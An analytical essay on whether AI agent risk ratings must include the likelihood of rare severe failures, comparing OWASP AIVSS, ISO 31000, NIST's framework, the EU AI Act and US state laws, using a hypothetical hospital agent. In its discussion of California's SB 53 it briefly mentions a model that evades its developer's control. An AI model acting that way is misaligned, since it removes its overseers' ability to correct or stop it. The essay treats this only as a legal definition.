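# Whether AI risk management must estimate the likelihood of rare but severe failures

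## The question and the terms it turns on

Risk management is the practice of working out what could go wrong, judging how much it matters, and reducing the danger to an agreed level. Engineers, banks and public-health bodies have practised it for decades, and they usually define risk by both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Several recent schemes for rating AI agents (software systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision) consider how bad a failure would be and the setting in which the agent works, but not how likely a failure is. Specialists disagree over whether such ratings amount to risk management, and over whether anyone can say how likely a rare and severe AI failure is.

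A hospital might connect an AI agent to its electronic medical records. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the medical researcher Jonathan Chen says such an agent could in theory retrieve a patient's information, reason about it, and order tests and medications directly. Suppose the hospital's security staff then discover that the agent keeps an administrator's credentials from one session to the next. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the same flaw, though not in a hospital, to illustrate AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents. The assessor starts with the flaw's score of 8.7 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software. The assessor then adds points for the agent's characteristics, including its freedom to act without human sign-off,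 the reach of its tools and its long-term memory. The total is 9.7, and OWASP labels any score of 9.0 or above "Critical".

The hospital's managers now know that the flaw could do great damage and that the agent's powers would make the damage worse, but not whether to expect it once a month or once a century, or how far the odds would fall if a doctor had to confirm every order. The closest OWASP's formula comes to likelihood is a multiplier for how far attackers have got: 1.00 if they are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. It applies only to the points added for the agent's characteristics, so the hospital's flaw would score 9.2 and stay Critical even with the lowest multiplier. The CVSS baseline reflects how difficult an attack is and what access it requires, which bears on likelihood, but it does not include an estimate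 of how often anyone will try. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

*Recursive Governance*, by Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), proposes the same kind of rating for bank agents, an impact score from 1 to 10 that measures the maximum harm a wrong or manipulated output could cause. An agent gets a 10 if it can write directly to a trading system or credit-decision engine without human confirmation. The paper combines this score with scores for the agent's autonomy and tools. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, describes its method as "consequence-driven" and multiplies four factors: the criticality of the system, the agent's autonomy, its permissions and the breadth of its impact. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), scores up to twelve characteristics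 from 1 to 3 and places an agent in the highest tier if any one reaches 3. Its example of a decision-support tool averages 1.42, below the 1.5 at which medium risk begins, but falls in the High Risk tier because some tools of this type, such as clinical and financial ones, handle regulated data.

Other agent frameworks include likelihood. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends a five-point scale for impact and another for likelihood, which runs from very likely to very rare.

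### The terms

Severity is how much harm a failure would cause. For example, giving the wrong dose to every patient on a ward is more severe than giving it to one patient. Context is the setting in which the agent operates, including which systems it can reach, who checks its actions, and how many people those actions affect. A severity-and-context score combines these two factors but does not include the probability of the failure.

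However, context also has some bearing on likelihood. Other things being equal, an agent that acts without review will do harm more often than one whose every order a doctor reads, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that both the likelihood and the severity of harm grow with an agent's freedom to act. A point for autonomy may therefore reflect a worse outcome, a more frequent one, or both, and nobody can tell which from the total score.

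Likelihood is how probable an event is, whether expressed in a word such as "rare" or as a number. Probability is likelihood expressed as a number or range of numbers for a stated period or number of uses. The difference matters because many people who would refuse to write down a probability will still sort events into likely and unlikely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes qualitative estimates, which use descriptive categories, from quantitative ones, which rest on measurement and statistics. It places semi-quantitative estimates, which attach numbers to otherwise verbal judgements, between the two. Its example of a semi-quantitative estimate is the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government plots threats such as pandemics and cyber attacks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity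 bands.

Risk criteria are the levels an organisation sets in advance to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They express the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, defines as the readiness to bear a risk to achieve an objective. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The hospital's patients face the residual risk, whatever the agent's score was before safeguards were added.

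### Where likelihood enters risk management

Standards divide up the work differently, but the sequence is much the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) starts with a planning stage, in which an organisation settles the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria. In the hospital, the steps that follow would look something like this.

| Step | What the hospital does | Part played by likelihood |
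|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the ways the agent could cause harm: a wrong dose, a leaked record, an intruder using its credentials | Small: staff ask what is possible, though they may drop what seems too remote |
| Analyse | Works out the consequences of each event and how likely it is | Central: this is where an estimate is made or left out |
| Evaluate | Compares the results with its risk criteria and decides whether to go ahead | Depends on the criteria: some cap the likelihood of a given harm, others rule out the harm altogether |
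| Treat | Adds safeguards until the residual risk is acceptable | Large: many safeguards make a harm less frequent without making it smaller |
| Monitor | Records failures and near misses once the agent is in use | Large: the counts correct the earlier estimate |

Omitting likelihood from the analysis step affects the later steps, and causes the most trouble at treatment. Requiring a doctor to confirm each medication order is meant to make a fatal dose less likely, and doesn't change how severe one would be. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, this requirement would not lower the hospital's tier, because their decision-support tool already leaves the final decision to a human and is still in the highest tier because of the data it handles. OWASP lets assessors reduce a score for safeguards by up to a third, so strong and tested safeguards would bring the hospital's 9.7 down to 6.5, or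 "Medium". But OWASP describes the size of that reduction as a provisional figure that the system's designers agreed on while awaiting data from real deployments, so a score that is a third lower does not mean a third fewer failures.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about these scores tend to run together matters that call for different kinds of answer.

Whether a score without likelihood counts as risk management depends on which standard or law one uses to define the term. Touzet and colleagues use the definition of risk in a guide to safety standards, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. By that definition, a score based on severity and context covers half of a risk. They set aside a broader standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

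Whether anyone can estimate the probability of rare and severe AI failures depends on the evidence from testing, incident records, and specialists' track record with similar estimates in other fields. The answer may differ from one failure to another. Touzet and colleagues expect estimation to be difficult for advanced AI because there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers train these systems on data instead of designing them part by part, which leaves no blueprint for predicting their behavior. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

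Whether decisions should depend on such estimates is a practical question. A hospital might have no use for an excellent estimate because the law forbids the deployment anyway or the safeguard costs almost nothing. If it can afford only one of two safeguards that protect against different failures, it might badly need even a poor estimate.

People often present an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A defender of severity-and-context scores may argue that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. That may be true, but it is a claim about evidence and does not make a measure of severity a measure of risk. A critic may reply that risk includes probability by definition, but the hospital would still lack a probability it could use. One can consistently hold that such a score falls short of risk management and that it is still the best guide available for some failures.

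### What "rare" refers to

Some uncertainty comes from variation that one can count. If the hospital's agent enters a million medication orders and gets the dose dangerously wrong in three, the hospital can estimate the failure rate, and more orders will make the estimate more precise. The hospital still won't be able to predict which order will go wrong next.

Other uncertainty, which specialists call epistemic, comes from not knowing enough about something that will happen once or not at all. One example is whether an intruder will use a flaw in one widely sold AI agent to disable many hospitals in the same week. There are too few comparable cases to calculate how often this happens. A probability here expresses how strongly the available knowledge supports the event, so two well-informed people can reasonably give different figures. Touzet and colleagues regard epistemic uncertainty as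 the main kind in advanced AI.

In practice, even a well-counted failure rate rests partly on a judgement that the future will resemble the sample. A rate measured last month describes the system as it was then. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that an outside provider can change the model an agent uses at any time, so an agent that a bank fully validated yesterday may be running on a different model today. NIST adds that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

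Countable failures also show why "rare" needs a unit, such as per order or per year. Suppose the agent makes a fatal error once in a million orders and the hospital places 2,000 orders a day. Over a year, that is 730,000 orders and an expected 0.73 fatal errors. If each order fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* orders is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here that is about 52 per cent, so an error that is very rare per order is more likely than not to happen within the year. Across 500 such hospitals, the expected number is 365 a year, or one a day.

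The independence assumption is questionable because copies of one model share its defects. If a faulty update causes the errors, many may occur at once. The yearly average can then stay the same even if most years have few errors and one is disastrous.

The right unit depends on the cause of the failure. A rate per order or per query suits mistakes that arise afresh each time the agent acts. For the retained credentials, the natural starting point is the share of deployments that have the flaw, because each installation either has it or does not. Attacks depend on attackers' choices, so a rate per year makes more sense for them. Risk criteria need a matching unit. A limit of one death in ten years cannot be compared with a failure rate per query until someone establishes how many queries there will be.

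### Three positions

One position is that organisations should estimate the probability of rare but severe failures, however roughly, and say how uncertain they are. Touzet and colleagues hold that risk modelling needs both scenarios, which trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimates of how likely and how harmful each scenario is. They argue that scenarios without these estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They accept that precise figures are not always feasible, and would use structured expert judgement where data are scarce. They propose that developers produce the estimates, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits society has set beforehand. They would also require firm guarantees against the most severe events, as other hazardous industries do.

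A contrary position is that any probability estimate for rare and severe AI failures would be a pretence. Its supporters see these failures as a case of deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on how to model the failure or what probabilities to use. They want organisations to act on what they can establish, such as the worst that could happen, the systems an agent can reach and whether anyone could reverse its actions. The Cloud Security Alliance method starts with the worst-case scenario if the system errs or somebody misuses it. Liu and colleagues support a similar practice for a different reason, which is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. A hospital that took this view would put the agent under its strictest controls because of what the agent could do, and would record no probability.

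An intermediate view is that a bound or an order of magnitude is often enough. Managers first calculate the break-even probability, the point at which their decision would change. Suppose a second check on the agent's orders costs the hospital $200,000 a year and would reliably prevent a failure costing $50 million. On expected cost alone, the check is worth buying if the failure has more than a 1-in-250 (0.4 per cent) chance of happening in a given year. The managers do not have to settle whether the true figure is 2 per cent or 20, because the check is worth buying at either. They would need a finer estimate only if the plausible range included probabilities both above and below 0.4 per cent.

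## What ISO 31000, the NIST framework and AI laws say about likelihood

The main standards and laws define risk differently and are not equally binding. International standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" for a recommendation. Laws also use "shall", usually with penalties for non-compliance. A hospital that leaves likelihood out of its assessment of a medication-ordering agent may therefore be disregarding advice or breaking a law, depending on which text applies.

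### ISO 31000 and its broad definition of risk

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing any type of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The definition mentions neither probability nor harm, but a note to it adds that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood.

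Likelihood also appears in ISO's guidance on risk analysis, which lists the likelihood of events and consequences first among the factors an analysis should consider. The others are the nature and size of the consequences, complexity and connectivity, timing and volatility, how well existing controls work, and the sensitivity and confidence levels of the analysis. A severity-and-context score covers the size of the consequences and some of the connectivity. If assessors adjust it for safeguards, as OWASP allows, it also partly covers controls.

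ISO also recommends that an organisation decide how to define and measure likelihood when it sets its risk criteria. It lists changing the likelihood and changing the consequences as separate ways to treat a risk, so a hospital needs some record of likelihood to tell whether having a doctor check each order has worked.

ISO 31000 defines likelihood broadly, as the chance of something happening. An organisation may determine it objectively or subjectively and describe it in general terms or mathematically. In a note, ISO explains that it chose "likelihood" because English speakers often take "probability" to be a mathematical term, and it wanted the broader meaning that the equivalent word has in many other languages. A hospital that writes "unlikely within a year, because an intruder would first need access to our network" has stated a likelihood. An assessor who lacks the data for a number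 can still choose a word and give reasons for it, so lack of data is a poor reason to omit likelihood under this standard.

ISO 31000 has three short sentences on rare and severe failures. They say that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and they recommend a combination of techniques. They do not name the techniques or explain what to do if the results conflict, but nothing in them suggests dropping likelihood from the analysis. ISO 31000 also says analysts should tell decision makers about differences of opinion, assumptions and the limits of their techniques, so a weak estimate is acceptable if its weaknesses are recorded.

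ISO 31000 is not binding. It tells organisations what they "should" do and presents itself as guidelines that they can customise. Even the level of risk belongs in an analysis only "where appropriate". A hospital that relied on OWASP's score alone would be ignoring a recommendation, but it would not be in breach of the standard. The wording may also change soon, because ISO is preparing a third edition. ISO's catalogue entry for *Risk management* lists the new edition as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 1 March 2026.

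### Risk matrices and measures of consequence alone

The 2018 text of ISO 31000 contains no risk matrix, though organisations often present one as the ISO 31000 method. Its bibliography has a single entry, IEC 31010, a catalogue of techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission. That catalogue, *Risk management* (2019), describes the matrix in an informative annex, which explains but sets no requirements. It lists the matrix under techniques for recording and reporting, separately from techniques for understanding consequences and likelihood, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks.

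In this arrangement, a matrix displays an estimate that analysts have reached in some other way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* page similarly describes the matrix as a screening tool that can help staff decide which issues to treat first. Filling in a matrix therefore does not explain where an organisation's likelihood bands came from. Critics also find mathematical faults in such matrices, which is a separate problem.

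IEC 31010 also contains the best support in any of these standards for rating severity alone. Its Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010* (2021), describes consequence-based metrics such as the maximum credible loss, the largest loss that analysts consider believable. Analysts mainly use these metrics when they have too little data to estimate likelihood or when they find it hard to define which controls could fail. In some systemic problems, people can identify a source of risk but find it very hard to specify the nature or likelihood of its consequences. The standard describes estimating a valid magnitude of risk from consequence and likelihood in these cases as "impossible".

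The retained credentials in the hospital's agent come close to that description, because security staff can see the flaw but don't know how many attackers will try to exploit it. A defender of OWASP's score could reasonably cite the standard and call the score a consequence-based metric. That would justify reporting it as a measure of possible loss, but not treating it as the level of risk, because the standard offers these metrics for cases in which analysts have no estimate of likelihood.

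The edition from Standards Malaysia also advises that analysts should not, in general, perform mathematical operations on ordinal scales, which rank items without fixing the distance between them. Several AI scores rely on such operations. Liu and colleagues average ratings that run from 1 to 3, and the Cloud Security Alliance multiplies its four factors. If a rating of 3 means only "worse than 2", neither an average nor a product has a settled meaning. According to the standard, qualitative and semi-quantitative ratings also support only general statements about how effective controls are, and OWASP's reduction of up to a third for safeguards is more exact than that.

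When someone does state a likelihood, the standard says they should specify the event, the period and the population. For example, a "5 per cent" chance that a supplier fails to deliver is vague because it could refer to 5 per cent of suppliers or 5 per cent of projects. An organisation that prefers a phrase such as "highly likely" should define it. The standard also warns that an average over all possible consequences loses information about the unlikely and severe ones. It says it does not include techniques for extreme values, so an organisation worried about an AI catastrophe has to look elsewhere for a method.

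### Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 42001

Committees that write safety standards use a narrower definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Touzet and colleagues use the same definition.

According to a note in Guide 51, the probability of harm includes how far people are exposed to a hazardous situation, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Many AI scores include exposure and human oversight under the heading of context, so they arguably contain some of what Guide 51 means by probability. But they omit the chance that the hazardous event occurs, which in the hospital's case is the chance that the agent orders a fatal dose or that an intruder takes over its credentials.

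ISO/IEC 42001, the standard written specifically for AI, is less clear (ISO/IEC, 2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes with which an organisation directs its work on AI. Auditors certify organisations against it, so "shall" has practical consequences. Under clause 6.1.2, an organisation shall assess the potential consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and societies. It shall also assess the realistic likelihood of the risks, but only "where applicable", a qualification that the clause does not attach to assessing consequences or to the next step, determining the levels of risk.

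ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security, has a similarly structured clause that requires an assessment of realistic likelihood unconditionally. The qualification in the AI standard therefore seems deliberate, although the clause does not explain it. It could be read narrowly, to mean that likelihood is inapplicable only when asking how likely the harm is makes no sense, for instance because the harm is already happening. A broader reading would make likelihood inapplicable whenever nobody has data.

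The generous reading fits badly with the rest of the clause. The organisation must still determine a level for each risk, compare it with its risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first. Its process must also be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. If the hospital assessed likelihood for wrong doses but not for intrusions, it would have to rank a risk with two components against a risk with one. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance explaining the standard omits the qualification and describes likelihood as a required part of the process.

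ISO/IEC also permits a stricter approach. It defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", but a note allows an organisation to adopt the definition used in its sector and gives Guide 51's, which includes probability, as an example. A medical-device maker that adopted Guide 51's definition could hardly then call probability inapplicable.

Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment, which is very like a severity-and-context score. The organisation must determine the potential consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking account of the technical and societal context. The clause does not mention likelihood, but the organisation must consider the impact assessment's results as one input among others in its risk assessment.

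The standard refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on how to do all this. The European edition of that document, ISO/IEC (2024), offers guidance on building risk management into AI activities, and organisations can again adapt this guidance to their circumstances. The duty on likelihood remains qualified.

### Likelihood in the NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST's later profile for generative AI, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, adds "(or likelihood)" after "probability", which suggests that NIST did not mean to require a number.

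NIST's framework is voluntary. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve under each. It states these outcomes in the present tense, without "shall" or "should", and users may select those that suit their needs and resources.

Govern concerns policies and responsibilities. One of its outcomes ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, but likelihood does not appear in any of them. NIST has compared its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and it pairs that outcome with the draft's clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. Under Map, the organisation documents its risk tolerances and describes the setting in which the system will operate.

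Under outcome MAP 5.1 of the NIST framework, the organisation identifies and documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", whether good or bad. It draws on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. The word "each" means that improbable impacts are included. Most of the listed evidence, though, comes from past events. It would help a hospital estimate how often an agent gets a dose wrong, but would help much less in estimating the likelihood of an attack that disables many hospitals at once.

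NIST's Measure function allows for risks that an organisation cannot quantify. Methods may be quantitative, qualitative or mixed. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation starts with the most significant risks and properly documents those it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 3.2, it considers ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet.

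These allowances concern measurement and do not cancel MAP 5.1. An organisation can identify a likelihood in words, and explain why it chose them, without measuring anything. The hospital could satisfy all three outcomes by recording that an intruder is unlikely to use the credentials this year, that nobody has measured the rate, and that its security staff will review attempted logins each month. A score of 9.7 alone would not satisfy any of them, however carefully it was calculated.

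MEASURE 2.6 is harder to meet. To meet it, an organisation must demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. If risk is a composite of probability and harm, this needs at least an upper limit on the probability of the worst outcomes. Documenting that a risk cannot be measured doesn't provide that limit, and NIST does not say how to reconcile the two provisions. An organisation could do so by setting its tolerance in terms other than probability, for example by ruling that no agent may place a medication order on its own.

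Under the Manage function, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found. In MANAGE 1.2, it ranks risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available, so a score without likelihood gives only one of the two properties of the risk needed for the ranking. MANAGE 2.1 concerns resources for reducing the magnitude or likelihood of harm. In MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risk to users and buyers of the system. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Literally adding risks would require numbers in the same units, as Standards Malaysia's edition of IEC 31010 explains in its passage on aggregation. NIST accepts qualitative methods, so it presumably uses "sum" loosely.

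### Catastrophic risks and the drafting of the NIST framework

In one passage, NIST seems to put severity ahead of likelihood. It states that where a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Its three examples are when significant harm is imminent, when severe harm is actually occurring, and when "catastrophic risks are present".

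The first two examples describe events that are happening or about to happen, so their likelihood is not in doubt. The third is ambiguous. If a catastrophic risk is present whenever a catastrophe is conceivable, the passage would require halting a great deal of work on advanced AI. If it is present only when a catastrophe is likely enough to matter, somebody has to decide how likely that is. NIST's definition of risk favours the second reading because it includes probability. But NIST does not set a threshold and says that it does not prescribe risk tolerance. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet settle what risk to tolerate.

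In July 2021, NIST asked for comments on a future AI risk management framework. Baum replied for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. He asked for procedures with "appropriate sensitivity to low-probability / high-severity risks", so that organisations would not look only at the scenarios that seemed most likely. He suggested calculating risk as R = P × C, where P is the probability of an event within a stated period and C is its consequences, including those for society.

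Suppose the hospital's agent has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a failure that costs $50 million. By this formula the risk is $100,000 a year. If the agent also makes 40 billing errors a year at $2,500 each, those cost $100,000 a year too. An organisation that attended only to frequent problems would see the billing errors and miss the other risk, which was Baum's concern. The formula gives both risks the same value, although the hospital might survive the billing errors indefinitely but not a single $50 million failure. IEC 31010 cautions that simply multiplying likelihood by consequence does not distinguish a rare disaster from a steady run of small losses.

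Baum conceded that many developers would be poorly equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of novel and rare events. He thought they might do better at assessing specific factors that affect both, although specialists might disagree about how those factors change the risk. This is close to an argument for severity-and-context scores, since an assessor can observe an agent's autonomy and permissions but not the chance of a catastrophe. But Baum wanted probability in the definition, and he proposed the factors as a step towards estimating it and the consequences. He suggested that NIST do research on how to get from the factors to those estimates.

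NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), which drew on the comments, partly addressed this concern. It named effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as a particular challenge, and called for emphasis on the aggregate risk from improbable events with grave consequences. Its draft Measure function included assessing the likelihood of events, but its draft Manage function had organisations prioritise risks by "measured severity".

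Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2023, ranks risks by impact and likelihood instead. That corrected an inconsistency, since the concept paper already defined risk by probability and consequences. Neither the chapter on framing risk nor the Core repeats the concept paper's language about improbable, high-consequence effects. Only the general rule in MAP 5.1 and the passage on ceasing development still cover such effects. NIST has announced that it is revising version 1.0, so both could change.

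### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. Under Article 3(2), risk is the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. But the Act sorts AI systems mostly by their intended use, rather than by estimating probability and severity.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs independent assessment under EU product law. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The same rules apply to a triage system even if its developer shows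 that it errs once in a million patients instead of once in a hundred.

Probability did play a part in drawing up the list, since under Recital 52 the listed systems should be those that pose a high risk of harm, considering both its severity and its probability. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. The conditions concern the system's function, such as whether it performs only a narrow procedural task, and not how often it fails. Systems that profile people do not qualify. When the European Commission considers adding uses to the list, Article 7 directs it to look at harm that has already occurred and at significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, among other criteria.

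Providers of high-risk systems have a firmer duty. Article 9 requires them to identify, estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to bring the residual risk to an acceptable level. Article 3(2) defines risk partly by probability, so estimating only severity does not amount to estimating risk. The Act does not prescribe a form for the estimate, so a reasoned estimate in words appears to be enough.

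The Act comes closest to requiring a number in its rules on testing. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. For example, a provider might require that a triage system miss no more than one heart attack in 200. Such a threshold applies to the error rate in a common task, and meeting it would provide little information about a failure that might occur once in ten years across all the hospitals using the product.

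Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the EU AI Act do not follow the risk-based approach it claims. He supports that approach in principle because it avoids over-regulation and keeps legal burdens in proportion to the danger. But he says the Act relies on broad, predefined categories instead of examining risk case by case, rests on limited empirical evidence, and does not properly weigh a system's benefits against its risks. The Act may therefore impose heavy duties on a harmless system in a listed area and few on a dangerous system outside the list. Ebers thinks regulators can fix much of this with tools the Act already provides.

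One reply is that EU institutions may act as a precaution against a serious danger before science has settled how probable it is, and a list of uses lets them do so. The list also tells companies in advance which rules apply and prevents them from escaping those rules by producing conveniently low estimates of their own. But the Commission's communication on the precautionary principle (2000) calls for a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible before anyone invokes the principle, and for measures that are proportionate and open to review as evidence arrives. This supports acting for a time without a probability estimate more than it supports keeping a category that nobody revisits.

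Another reply is that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks, as the digital rights organisation Access Now argued in 2021, before the Commission had published its proposal. On this view, a person whom a hiring system rejects because of her ethnicity has been wronged, even if the system rarely does this. Multiplying a low probability by a moderate harm gives a small number, which is easy to trade off against commercial benefits.

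The objection is persuasive for bans, since a legislature can forbid a practice without calculating how often it causes harm. It is weaker for high-risk systems, which the Act permits subject to safeguards, because choosing between safeguards requires some idea of how often each would prevent a violation. Both replies may justify a fixed list as policy, but neither answers Ebers's point about consistency, because the Act defines risk by probability and severity while the list sorts systems by severity and context.

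### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act uses a different trigger for general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act classes models with such capabilities as carrying "systemic risk", which their providers must assess and reduce. The presumption doesn't require an estimate of how likely any harm is.

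The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Their estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and may take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code's examples include a single label such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that ranks probability as "unlikely" and severity as "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

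OWASP's system also labels the hospital's agent "critical", so its result could look identical to a signatory's. But a signatory's label has to reflect a judgement about probability as well as severity, whereas OWASP's can stay the same whether the failure is common or very rare. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether it reflects probability, which is a weakness of the Code's permissive list of formats.

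The Code also does not require developers to use their probability estimates when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories make that decision using tiers of systemic risk, which they must define in terms of the model's capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. A developer can therefore produce its probability estimate and still satisfy the Code with tiers based only on capability thresholds, which developers' own safety frameworks often use.

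### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and covers developers of the most computationally demanding models. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

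The legislature thus defined severity in numbers of people and dollars but described likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "material". Those words exclude far-fetched scenarios, but one lawyer might put the cut-off at one in a hundred and another at one in a million. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They need not give a probability in either. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, which gives voluntary texts such as NIST's and ISO's some indirect influence over what a developer must disclose.

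The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. To meet the definition, a model had to cause or materially enable the harm through a weapon of mass destruction or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition describes an outcome, not its likelihood. The bill addressed likelihood by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

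American courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the probability and gravity of an injury against the burden of preventing it, a test they trace to a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. The bill did not require a numerical probability, but a developer with no view of how likely an injury was would struggle to defend itself under that test. The governor and legislature later agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

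### What the texts imply for a severity-and-context score

| Text | Definition of risk | Duty to assess likelihood | Duty to give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000:2018 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Recommended ("should") | No |
| IEC 31010:2019, in the edition from Standards Malaysia | Builds on ISO 31000 | Depends on the technique; allows consequence-only metrics where data are insufficient | No |
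| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Built into the definition | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Effect of uncertainty | "Shall", but only "where applicable" | No |
| NIST AI framework 1.0 | Composite of probability and consequences | An expected outcome for each identified impact; voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Probability of harm combined with its severity | "Shall" for providers of high-risk systems; the high-risk list itself is fixed | No for rare harms; testing needs probabilistic thresholds |
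| EU Code of Practice | Uses the Act's terms | Yes, for signatories | No; a verbal label is enough |
| California SB 53 | Foreseeable and material risk of a defined catastrophe | Implied by the definition | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No general definition; defines critical harm as an outcome | Implied by "unreasonable risk" | No |

An organisation can use a severity-and-context score to decide how closely to examine a system. EU legislators do something similar when they list high-risk uses, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a comparable exercise in its impact assessment. A hospital, for example, could send every agent that scores above 9.0 to a full review. But if it recorded the score as the review's finding on how risky the agent is, it would leave out likelihood, which NIST, Guide 51 and the EU Act all include in the meaning of risk.

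Adding the missing component need not take much work. For the retained credentials, the hospital could write that it considers misuse unlikely in the coming year, define "unlikely" as less than one chance in ten, give its reasons and name the person who will review the judgement. None of the standards or laws would require a more precise figure for a failure of this kind, so the objection that nobody can calculate the probability of a rare AI failure does not generally apply to them.

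Such an entry may still be too coarse for the decision. The second check on the agent's orders had a break-even probability of 0.4 per cent a year, and "less than one in ten" includes probabilities both above and below that. The hospital could therefore satisfy every text in the table and still not know whether to pay for the check.

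## Safety standards that rate severity and context instead of probability

Long before AI agents existed, engineers struggled to estimate how often software fails. In several fields, safety standards committees responded by asking assessors to judge how much harm a failure could do and how much the software controls, rather than estimate its failure rate. These standards are the best precedents that defenders of severity-and-context scores can cite.

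### Software in US military equipment

MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), is the US Department of Defense standard that military programmes and their contractors use to find and reduce hazards in equipment. It defines risk as a combination of an accident's severity and probability. Section 4.4 makes a partial exception for software. The department argues that nobody can base a software function's failure probability on historical data, because contractors generally write software for one application, and that methods for estimating hardware reliability do not apply to software. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps until some wear out and count the failures. Software instead fails when it meets conditions that its programmers handled wrongly, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise.

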